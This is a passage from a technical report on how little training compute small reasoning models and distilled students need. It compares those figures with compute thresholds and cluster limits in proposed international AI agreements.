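This is strong evidence about the effect of content, because the two sets had the same length and format, but it is limited to one puzzle that needs very little knowledge. A few million tokens might teach a model to check its arithmetic without preparing it for competition mathematics.

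*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two base models on ordinary mathematics problems. Under RL, Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and better. Llama tended to state an answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

To find out what Llama was missing, researchers gave it short mid-training runs of 20 billion tokens and applied the same RL to each version. One collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to large gains after RL. Another, FineMath-4plus, led to hardly any, and the model kept repeating itself. Both runs used the same number of tokens on the same subject, so the difference came from the quality of the text. Adding long reasoning traces improved results further but also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in score.

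The amount of mid-training also mattered. In a longer run, the base model scored about the same after 70 billion tokens as after 100 billion, but the 100-billion-token version did better after RL. As with the Qwen and Llama students, the difference didn't show up in tests of the base model, only after later training.

For their final recipe, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion more with a falling learning rate. In one version of the last stage, 30 percent of the data was long reasoning traces. Before RL, the resulting model scored 25.8 on MATH-500, up from 7.4 for the original model. After RL, it roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B.

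Training the 3B model on the 220 billion tokens took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2 percent of its original pretraining compute, assuming that pretraining used 9 trillion tokens. But much of the text came from a 74-billion-token collection that the researchers rewrote with Llama 3.1 70B. Producing that collection took about 10^22 FLOP, more than twice as much as training the 3B model on the whole mixture.

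Both studies measured success after RL, which depends more on what the base model can already do than distillation does. Training on Gandhi's Countdown traces was a small amount of distillation, and it was enough to remove Llama's disadvantage on that puzzle. This may be why DeepSeek's Llama 8B student came within 5 AIME points of its Qwen 7B student. A base model that responds badly to RL may still be a reasonable one to distil into.

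### Mid-training as a repair for a weak base

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. It trained each model on about 27 billion tokens of general web text, mathematics, code and science, including long reasoning traces. For an 8B model, this takes 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/550 of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows five of the models before any RL.

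| Base model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1, 16.5 | 6.5, 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0, 28.9 | 1.7, 70.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.5, 37.2 | 26.1, 81.1 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 2.1, 19.2 | 49.5, 76.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.8, 32.9 | 26.9, 80.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from learning how to answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.5 on MATH-500 here, but 20.8 when Wang and colleagues put four solved examples in the prompt. A rise from 20.8 to 73.5 is still very large for so little training.

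The scores before RL come from next-token prediction on text that includes teachers' traces, so they are more relevant to distillation than *OctoThinker*'s results. DeepSeek's student started from the same Llama base and scored 50.4 on AIME 2024 without mid-training, compared with 16.5 here, which suggests that mid-training isn't essential to distillation. But the two recipes used different data, and Runwal and colleagues limited each text to about 8,000 tokens, which would cut many long traces short.

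The evidence that mid-training matters is much stronger for RL. Runwal and colleagues applied RL directly to four of the original bases. For three of them, AIME scores stayed near zero or failed to improve consistently. Nemotron-H improved moderately, perhaps because its pretraining contained more mathematics. The mid-trained versions of all four did much better. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score after RL was 0.12 without mid-training and 0.38 after mid-training on text with added reasoning.

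Most of the benefit came early. Training Granite-4 Micro, a 3B model from IBM, on 10 billion tokens of mixed mathematics and code raised its average mathematics score from 26.3 to 40.2. Tripling the number of tokens added only 2 more points.

Runwal and colleagues also applied one mid-training recipe to copies of Granite-4 Micro from three points in its pretraining. After mid-training, the copy from the third phase scored 9.4 on AIME 2024, the copy from the fourth phase scored 10.0, and the finished base, which had also been trained on long documents, scored 23.6. The ordinary training in the fourth phase therefore added almost nothing to the score, while the long-document stage may have added a lot. This result comes from a single model, and the researchers treat it as preliminary.

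All these repairs started from released models or their late checkpoints. They show that a small amount of well-chosen text can fix a specific weakness in a base model after extensive pretraining, but not that it could do so after very little.

### How much reasoning data a base needs

A much smaller experiment suggests how little exposure can be enough. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. They could vary the number of steps in a problem separately from its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

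In one test, pretraining included problems of up to 20 steps in a familiar setting, but only two-step problems in a rare one. RL then used both settings equally. When the rare setting made up 0.1 percent of pretraining or less, the model's skills did not transfer to it during RL. When it made up 1 percent, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems there. Pretraining had to include the basic elements of the rare setting, but not long solutions in it.

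Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed post-pretraining compute budget between mid-training and RL. They started with a model pretrained on problems of 2 to 10 steps, trained it in both stages on problems of 11 to 14 steps, and tested it on problems of 15 to 20 steps. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on these hardest problems. On the 11-to-14-step problems, spending most of the compute on mid-training gave the best single-attempt scores.

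The experiment has no distillation stage, so the 1 percent figure applies only to RL. The models were also tiny, the problems were uniform, and a real subject has far more basic elements than a zoo puzzle.

More reasoning data isn't always better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied the balance between single facts and traces that combine them. In their artificial world, a fact states that a certain relation leads from one of 64 entities to another. A trace follows several relations in a row. The model sees every fact on its own, but the traces use only some of them, and the test is whether it can chain the rest. Training minimises

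L = β L_facts + (1 − β) L_traces

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on single facts. A mixture did better than either kind of data alone. Longer chains generally called for a higher share of single facts, which is surprising, since longer chains also give the model more to learn about combining them. One explanation is that long traces use up the training budget while covering few facts.

This result comes from a one-layer transformer, so it doesn't show what mix of data to use, but it does suggest that a developer couldn't replace almost all ordinary text with traces. Akter and colleagues tried only one proportion, 20 percent, and their best model was still trained on 800 billion tokens of general text.

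Developers have already begun to pretrain on much larger amounts of reasoning traces. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that every stage of the model's pretraining included long traces, and cites *Front-Loading Reasoning* as the reason. In early stages the model read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so the developers shortened the traces and kept the answers. In a later stage of 1.2 trillion tokens, traces made up more than half of the text, or over 600 billion tokens. This is at least 60 times as many as DeepSeek's students read in fine-tuning, and a 6ND estimate would count all of them as pretraining.

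## Small reasoning models trained from scratch on fewer tokens

A few developers have tried to build a complete reasoning model with little pretraining compute. Meta's MobileLLM-R1, with just under a billion parameters, solved 15.5 percent of AIME 2024 problems after about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP of pretraining, a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek's smallest base. The French company Pleias used under 10^21 FLOP for models whose main strength is recalling encyclopedia articles. Mistral AI got much higher scores from models with 3 billion parameters or more, which it made by cutting down a larger model. All three companies relied on larger, already trained models.

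### Selected text in place of more text

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, questioned the assumption that a small model needs more than 10 trillion tokens before it can reason. They pretrained models with 140 million, 360 million and 950 million parameters on 4 trillion tokens each, then added 200 billion tokens of mid-training. For the largest, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 9.5 × 10^8 × 4.2 × 10^12 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

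The pretraining text came from public datasets that together hold about 1.8 trillion tokens. To find out which datasets mattered, the researchers trained test models with one dataset left out at a time and calculated

impact of a dataset = loss without it − loss with it

on small sets of code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, did the most harm on all three. It made up 64 percent of the first half of pretraining and 55 percent of the second, so even this carefully chosen mixture was mostly general web text.

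The researchers set the final proportions with influence scores, which estimate how much training on one example would lower a model's loss on another. The second half of pretraining contained much more mathematics than the first. The OpenWebMath dataset has only 12.6 billion tokens, but the published proportions imply that the model trained on about 600 billion tokens from it, repeating each page roughly 48 times.

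After general instruction tuning, the models were trained for four passes over 6.2 million reasoning examples distilled from larger models, nearly eight times as many examples as DeepSeek used. The table compares the 950M model with Qwen3-0.6B and DeepSeek's smallest student, as tested by Zhao and colleagues. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Pretraining FLOP | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
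|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 2.4 × 10^22 | 74.0 | 67.5 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 1.5B student | 1.7 × 10^23 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 23.4 | 19.9 |

Zhao and colleagues claim that MobileLLM-R1 matches or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several benchmarks with 11.7 percent of the tokens. That is fair for competition mathematics and code, but Qwen scores 12 points higher on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The saving in compute is also smaller than the saving in tokens. MobileLLM-R1 has 1.6 times as many parameters as Qwen, so it took about 19 percent of Qwen's pretraining compute.

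The researchers also write that they did not expose the model to benchmark data during training, but their list of mid-training data includes the training problems of GSM8K and seven other benchmarks. These problems are separate from the test questions, though they give the model practice at the same kind of problem. AIME and MATH are not on the list.

### The same fine-tuning for rival models

The paper's headline comparison is between the AIME score of 15.5 and the scores of two larger models with public training data, OLMo-2 (0.6) and SmolLM2 (0.3). This is weak evidence about pretraining because those two models weren't fine-tuned on the same reasoning traces.

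Zhao and colleagues ran a much more informative test, in which they trained every model for one pass over the same 6.2 million examples. The 4 trillion token count for SmolLM2-360M comes from *It's All Training* (2026), a paper by Pleias and several universities. The compute figures for the two largest models are minimums, based on the assumption that SmolLM2-1.7B was trained on at least as many tokens as the 360M version, and OLMo-2 on at least the 3 trillion used for the earlier OLMo-1B.

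| Starting model | Parameters | Pretraining FLOP | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 362 million | 8.7 × 10^21 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 359 million | 9.0 × 10^21 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 949 million | 2.4 × 10^22 | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.48 billion | at least 2.7 × 10^22 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | at least 4.1 × 10^22 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 7.4 |

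The two 360M models give the cleanest comparison because they are the same size, used nearly the same compute, and were trained on the same reasoning examples. Meta's solved almost four times as many MATH problems. Among the three larger models, the one that used the most compute under these assumptions did worst, scoring 16 points below Meta's on MATH.

Meta's lead over OLMo-2 also shrinks in this test. OLMo-2's general-use release scored 19.2 on MATH-500, but after fine-tuning on the reasoning examples, the model scored 53.0, within 5 points of MobileLLM-R1. Most of the gap in the headline comparison therefore came from differences in fine-tuning.

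Scores before fine-tuning were again poor predictors of scores afterward. With four solved examples in the prompt, the OLMo-2 base scored 5.2 on MATH-500 and the SmolLM2 base scored 11.6, but after fine-tuning, the OLMo-2 student scored 12 points higher than the SmolLM2 student.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Each competing model had already gone through its own developers' instruction tuning. Meta's models were also trained during mid-training to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so better text may not explain their whole advantage.

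Zhao and colleagues also varied the subject of the traces. The 950M model scored 57.4 on MATH and zero on LiveCodeBench after fine-tuning on mathematics traces alone, compared with 16.2 on MATH and 12.0 on LiveCodeBench after code traces alone. If fine-tuning taught only a general habit of writing out reasoning, the mathematics traces should have helped with code too. But the zero could also mean that the model never learned to output its programs in a format the test accepts.

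### Pretraining on synthetic text alone

Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025) uses no ordinary web text. The dataset starts from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteers have marked as vital. For each passage, one language model writes a question. A second model receives both and writes a reasoning trace that leads to the answer, without revealing that it had the passage. Other parts of the dataset cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied documents. Pleias left out programming.

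Pleias combines pretraining and distillation into one stage by training models on SYNTH's questions, reasoning traces and answers from the first step, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

In November 2025, Pleias released two models, each trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. Baguettotron has 321 million parameters, and training it took about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Monad has 56 million parameters and took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The company says the final training runs took under 1,000 H100-hours.

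Pleias' model card, *Monad* (2025), reports that Monad scores close to 30 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gives 25. It scores 8 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 8 percent on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The GSM8K score is low, but better than it looks for a model this small. Zhao and colleagues measured 4.1 percent for the finished MobileLLM-R1-140M and 2.4 percent for SmolLM2-135M, although under different test conditions.

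Pleias claims in its model card that the larger model, *Baguettotron*, comes close to Qwen's 0.6B model on the same three tests. All these scores are Pleias' own.

The 2026 paper adds a 600M model and a mixture-of-experts model with about a billion active parameters. Pleias trained the 600M model on 158 billion tokens using 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/230 of the compute for Qwen3-0.6B. In Pleias' tests, Qwen3-0.6B scored an average of 4.7 points higher on 22 multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.7 points higher on 8 open-ended ones.

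The result is impressive for the compute used, but the benchmarks cover a narrow range of ability. The 600M model averaged 42.2 on the multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25. Many of these tests cover knowledge of fields such as medicine, finance or geography, and none of the results show whether the model could solve competition mathematics problems.

To isolate the effect of the pretraining data, *It's All Training* compares the 600M model with two copies that differ only in pretraining text. One was trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither could give valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the researchers fine-tuned both on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions.

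| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning | Multiple-choice average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | conversations and exam questions | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | conversations and exam questions | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | none | 42.2 | 24.3 |

This is good evidence that a small model learns more from questions and answers than from the same number of tokens of ordinary text. It's weaker evidence about distillation, because the fine-tuning data for the two copies contained no reasoning traces. Either copy might have done much better after training on millions of traces, as OLMo-2 did.

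Pleias also retrained the 600M model on SYNTH with the reasoning traces removed. The multiple-choice average fell only from 42.2 to 41.8, and the open-ended average fell from 24.3 to 22.0. Scores on two benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one on nuclear engineering, fell by 9 and 10 points, but Pleias trained each version only once. Most of SYNTH's advantage on these tests seems to come from its question-and-answer format and choice of subjects, and less from the reasoning traces.

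### Cutting down a larger model

A developer who already has a good large model can shrink it instead of training a smaller one from scratch. Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least, and distillation then trains what is left to imitate the original. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral AI turned a 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1, into models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters.

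They pruned in three ways:

- They removed whole layers, keeping those that most increased the size of the numbers passing through them.
- They narrowed the connections between layers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most, and discarded the rest.
- Inside each layer, they removed the units with the weakest average output.

The pruned model then trained on new text with the 24B parent as its teacher. At each position, training minimised

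Σ T(v) log(T(v) / S(v))

where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the parent and the child give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two agree completely. This is the older form of distillation, in which the child learns from the parent's probabilities and not only from the text.

Once the 14B model had recovered, the researchers pruned a copy to 8B, then repeated the process to reach 3B. They trained the models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. For the 3B model that is 1.8 to 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of MobileLLM-R1-950M.

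The 3B base scored 60.1 on MATH, compared with 55.8 for its parent and 40.5 for Qwen3-4B. It evidently kept its parent's mathematical ability when it was shrunk, or regained it from training on the new text. The smaller models retained factual knowledge less well, with TriviaQA scores falling from 79.3 for the parent to 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2 as size decreased.

Mistral turned each base into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on traces and then applying RL. The 3B model scored 77.5 on AIME 2024 and 53.4 on GPQA Diamond, and the 14B model scored 89.8 and 71.2. Liu and colleagues label these figures pass@16, but the scores are probably averages over 16 attempts. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 99 percent of them right at least once in 16 tries.

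When fine-tuned on traces, the 3B model at first repeated itself and sometimes never stopped generating text. Training it to match the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, fixed this. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also did worse when trained on long traces than on short ones, so very small student models may need more than a teacher model's written traces.

During pretraining, the 14B model learned more from its 24B parent than from Mistral Medium 3, which is larger and more capable. During later fine-tuning, it learned more from Mistral Medium 3.

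### Computation that the token counts leave out

The 6ND figures for all these models cover only each model's own final training run. Generating the SYNTH dataset took far more compute than pretraining the 600M model on it. *It's All Training* puts generating the final dataset at 6,145 H100-hours, or 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 20 percent, and pretraining the 600M model at 843 H100-hours. Pleias divides the dataset's hours among four models, which brings the total for the 600M model to 2,379 H100-hours. A project that produced only that model would need nearly 7,000.

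Failed attempts and experiments add to the compute used in the final runs. In its 2025 announcement, Pleias counted 20,000 H100-hours for the whole project, over 20 times the figure for the final runs. The 2026 paper lists 16,044 hours, excluding the two comparison models. At 20 percent utilisation, those 16,044 hours come to about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly half the pretraining compute of MobileLLM-R1-950M.

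Meta's project had similar overheads. Zhao and colleagues spent 6,800 GPU-hours on choosing data, compared with about 38,600 on training. The 6,800 hours don't include a test of four learning rates, in which each model trained on about a trillion tokens. If those models were full size, the test took almost as much compute as the final run.

Fine-tuning was probably not a minor part of the compute either, because pretraining was so short and the set of traces so large. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of about 600 GPU-hours, but they also report that the reasoning stage took 2.5 days on 128 GPUs, or nearly 7,700 GPU-hours. The higher figure would be a fifth of the time for pretraining and mid-training, whereas DeepSeek's fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train its base models.

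Larger models did some of the work in every case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to read the 200 billion tokens of Meta's mid-training to act as teacher, which took

2 × 8 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP

or 13 percent on top of the 950M model's own figure. Pretraining the Llama model in the first place had taken 30 times as much compute as the student.

For Ministral 3, the teacher's share is much bigger. The 24B parent uses 2 × 24 = 48 billion FLOP to read a token, while training the 3B model on the same token takes 6 × 3 = 18 billion. The 3B model also descends from the 14B and 8B ones. If each step used one trillion tokens, the whole sequence took

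(6 × (14 + 8 + 3) + 3 × 48) × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is slightly more than the 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP needed to train a 3B model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. Mistral got three models for that compute, so the method made sense for the company, but someone who wanted only the smallest might not save any compute. Pretraining the parent took another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP if Mistral used 15 trillion tokens.

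Pleias used only 133 million tokens from its strongest teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to fine-tune the smaller models that generated most of its dataset. The full dataset has almost 80 billion tokens, 600 times as many. But the main generator was a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, and Qwen3-8B, which Pleias used for the arithmetic, took about 3,000 times as much compute to pretrain as Pleias used to train its 600M model.

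### Reasoning without much knowledge

The small models that do well in mathematics still do poorly on tests of general knowledge. The MMLU scores below, which measure general knowledge, are for the base models, and the AIME scores are for the finished reasoning models.

| Model | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 9.0 × 10^21 | too low to measure reliably | 26.8 |
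| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 2.4 × 10^22 | 15.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 11.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 1.8 to 5.4 × 10^22, excluding its parent | 77.5 | 70.7 |

None of the models under a billion parameters shows broad expert knowledge. On MMLU, the 360M model scores barely above chance, and the 950M model gets fewer than half of the questions right. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces didn't help, and the 950M model's score fell to about 44 afterward. Qwen3-0.6B did only slightly better after training on 36 trillion tokens, so more text alone doesn't seem to fix the problem at this size.

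One reason is that a small network can store few facts. *It's All Training* cites estimates that a transformer can store between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 950 million parameters could therefore store 240 to 430 megabytes, however long it trains. The paper also cites an experiment in which mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. If that holds for ordinary web text, careful data selection should matter most for the smallest models.

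Training on selected sources can leave a model with narrow knowledge, as Pleias' models show. The mixture-of-experts model declined to answer questions about 67 percent of 600 Wikipedia subjects outside its source articles. When it did answer, 62 percent of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82 percent for subjects in the dataset. OLMoE, a web-trained model with the same number of active parameters, declined 7 percent of the time, and 81 percent of its checkable claims were correct.

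A developer can add one specialty with little compute, though. Pleias generated 460 million tokens from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned its 600M model on them. One pass over that text takes about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The model's score on a telecommunications exam rose from 41.6 to 56.7 percent.

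## How the compute compares with proposed limits on clusters and training runs

Several researchers have drafted agreements that would cap the compute of a training run, the size of an unmonitored cluster, or both. The most detailed draft would ban the pretraining of three of the six base models DeepSeek used and require advance approval for the other three. It would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. On 16 H100s, pretraining the smallest base model would take at least four months, while training any of the six on R1's traces would take ten days or less.

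### The limits and the reasons for them

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. Four of their rules concern compute:

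- Training a new model may use at most 10^24 FLOP.
- A developer must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, give inspectors access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Training after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or RL, may use at most 10^23 FLOP. The same ceiling covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement, which people could keep using.
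- Countries must place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors monitor what the chips do.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

The proposed limits are partly guesswork. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and argues that this uncertainty calls for a low limit. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It doesn't consider today's leading models dangerous in the relevant sense, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP leaves some margin.

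Part of that margin allows for technical progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data suggests a faster fall. It also expects one or two years to pass before an agreement takes effect. After two years at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 now, which is more than twice R1's compute, so the margin would be gone. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on more efficient training as well.

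MIRI set the reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and because hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. By inspecting runs above the threshold, the coalition could also see whether algorithms were still improving. MIRI set a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on later training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. An agreement could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them.

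The 16-chip limit is meant to spare ordinary users. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest a lower limit on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where the page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* proposes letting individuals own "(say) eight" H100s without monitoring. They argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone, so it isn't worth trying to find the largest safe cluster.

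Earlier proposals set limits only on training compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21, with a review at least once a year. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, recommends the same initial threshold for the ban and would have an international body update it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a stricter plan by Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP.

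The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much training compute as MIRI would. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he has since revised, he proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used at the time of writing. He would also cap the running speed of a finished model at 10^20 FLOP per second. He intends the caps to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and relies on legal liability and licensing to control weaker systems.

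| Proposal | Training ban | Reporting or regulation | Clusters that need monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | above 10^24 FLOP | above 10^22 FLOP | more than 16 H100s |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | no figure | no figure | more than 8 H100s |
| Miotti | above 10^24 FLOP | above 10^21 FLOP | no figure |
| Bilge | above 10^23 FLOP, outside a joint laboratory | no figure | no figure |
| Aguirre | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s or more |

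### How long 16 chips would take

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

days = C / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

where C is the training compute and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and 50 percent utilisation. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP

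a day, and reach 10^24 in 730 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day and take five years.

The table applies both speeds to the compute estimates from earlier sections. Three rows show MIRI's own limits for comparison.

| Training run | FLOP | Days at MIRI's speed | Days at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4,600 | 11,500 |
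| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2,560 | 6,400 |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2,740 |
| *MIRI's ban on training* | 10^24 | 730 | 1,830 |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.0 × 10^23 | 585 | 1,460 |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 526 | 1,315 |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 124 | 311 |
| *MIRI's ceiling on later training* | 10^23 | 73 | 183 |
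| Pretraining an 8B model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 35 | 88 |
| Pretraining MobileLLM-R1-950M | 2.4 × 10^22 | 18 | 44 |
| *MIRI's threshold for reporting* | 10^22 | 7 | 18 |
| Distilling R1 into a 32B student | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and the records for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that few developers would achieve the assumed speed. At the speed of NVIDIA's 8-bit benchmark, 16 H100s would need about 920 days to train that model on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 526 in the table. At the rate implied by Meta's reported chip-hours, they would need more than ten years. An optimistic speed is still sensible for setting a limit, because it shows how soon a skilled team could reach that limit.

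The table covers only the final training run. Failed runs, side experiments and data preparation are left out, and they can take longer than the run itself. Based on the chip-hours Pleias reported, pretraining its 600M model would take 16 H100s about two days. All the work listed for its 2026 paper, including generating the dataset and training other models, would take them 42 days.

Preparation can take up most of the time in distillation too. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create its fine-tuning data, which would take 13 days on 16 chips of the same kind. That is several times longer than training the 32B student takes at either speed.

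### Which base models each limit would catch

MIRI's proposed ban would prohibit pretraining runs above 10^24 FLOP. Three of the six base models that DeepSeek distilled R1 into exceeded that limit (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B), as did Qwen3-8B and R1's own base model. The other three, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, took between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a range in which developers would have to report a run and get it approved.

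Llama 3.1 8B's training compute is close enough to the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP that the counting method matters. Counting operations gives a total below the limit, while the estimate from Meta's chip-hours is about twice the limit. The draft counts operations, so the run would be legal, but an inspector who knew only the chip-hours could easily conclude that it wasn't.

Using 8-bit arithmetic would shorten a training run but wouldn't help a developer stay under the limit, because the draft's definition counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting the lower-precision operations that developers normally use.

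The models that reached useful mathematical ability with the least pretraining, NVIDIA's 8B model with early reasoning data and MobileLLM-R1-950M, also fall in MIRI's reporting band. Both would be legal with approval, and 16 chips could train either in three months or less. The smaller models in earlier sections that used less than 10^22 FLOP did poorly on hard mathematics. On present evidence, MIRI's reporting threshold is just below the compute a base model needs to support a student with some ability in competition mathematics.

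Better data could change that. NVIDIA's model came close to DeepSeek's Llama 8B student in mathematics with a fifteenth of the pretraining compute. This comparison overstates the saving, but a fifteenfold reduction would equal about two and a half years of progress at MIRI's threefold annual rate. It would cut the time needed on 16 chips from 526 days to 35, which makes it matter more than the choice of cluster limit. MIRI says its restrictions on research would limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent".

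Distillation uses less compute than any of the training limits in MIRI's proposed agreement. Even DeepSeek's 70B student took about half the amount that developers would have to report, and about 5 percent of the ceiling on post-training. Mistral's pruning method comes much closer to that ceiling. Retraining the pruned 14B model takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion tokens, so using more than 1.2 trillion tokens would exceed the ceiling if the parent model predated the agreement.

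Miotti's ban has the same 10^24 FLOP threshold as MIRI's, but it prohibits possessing and using systems above that threshold as well as developing them. If regulators counted a student's compute together with its base's, as Epoch AI does, owning DeepSeek's 32B student would be illegal. His 10^21 FLOP threshold for regulation would cover almost every model in the table on its own, including the 32B student's fine-tuning. A single H100 could pass that threshold in 12 days at MIRI's figure for its speed, so regulators could hardly enforce it by looking for clusters.

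Under Bilge's limit of 10^23 FLOP, only the joint laboratory could pretrain any of the six DeepSeek bases, even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Individual developers could still train NVIDIA's 8B model or MobileLLM-R1-950M. Of the proposed bans, this one comes closest to separating the commercial bases behind distilled models from those that developers deliberately built with little compute.

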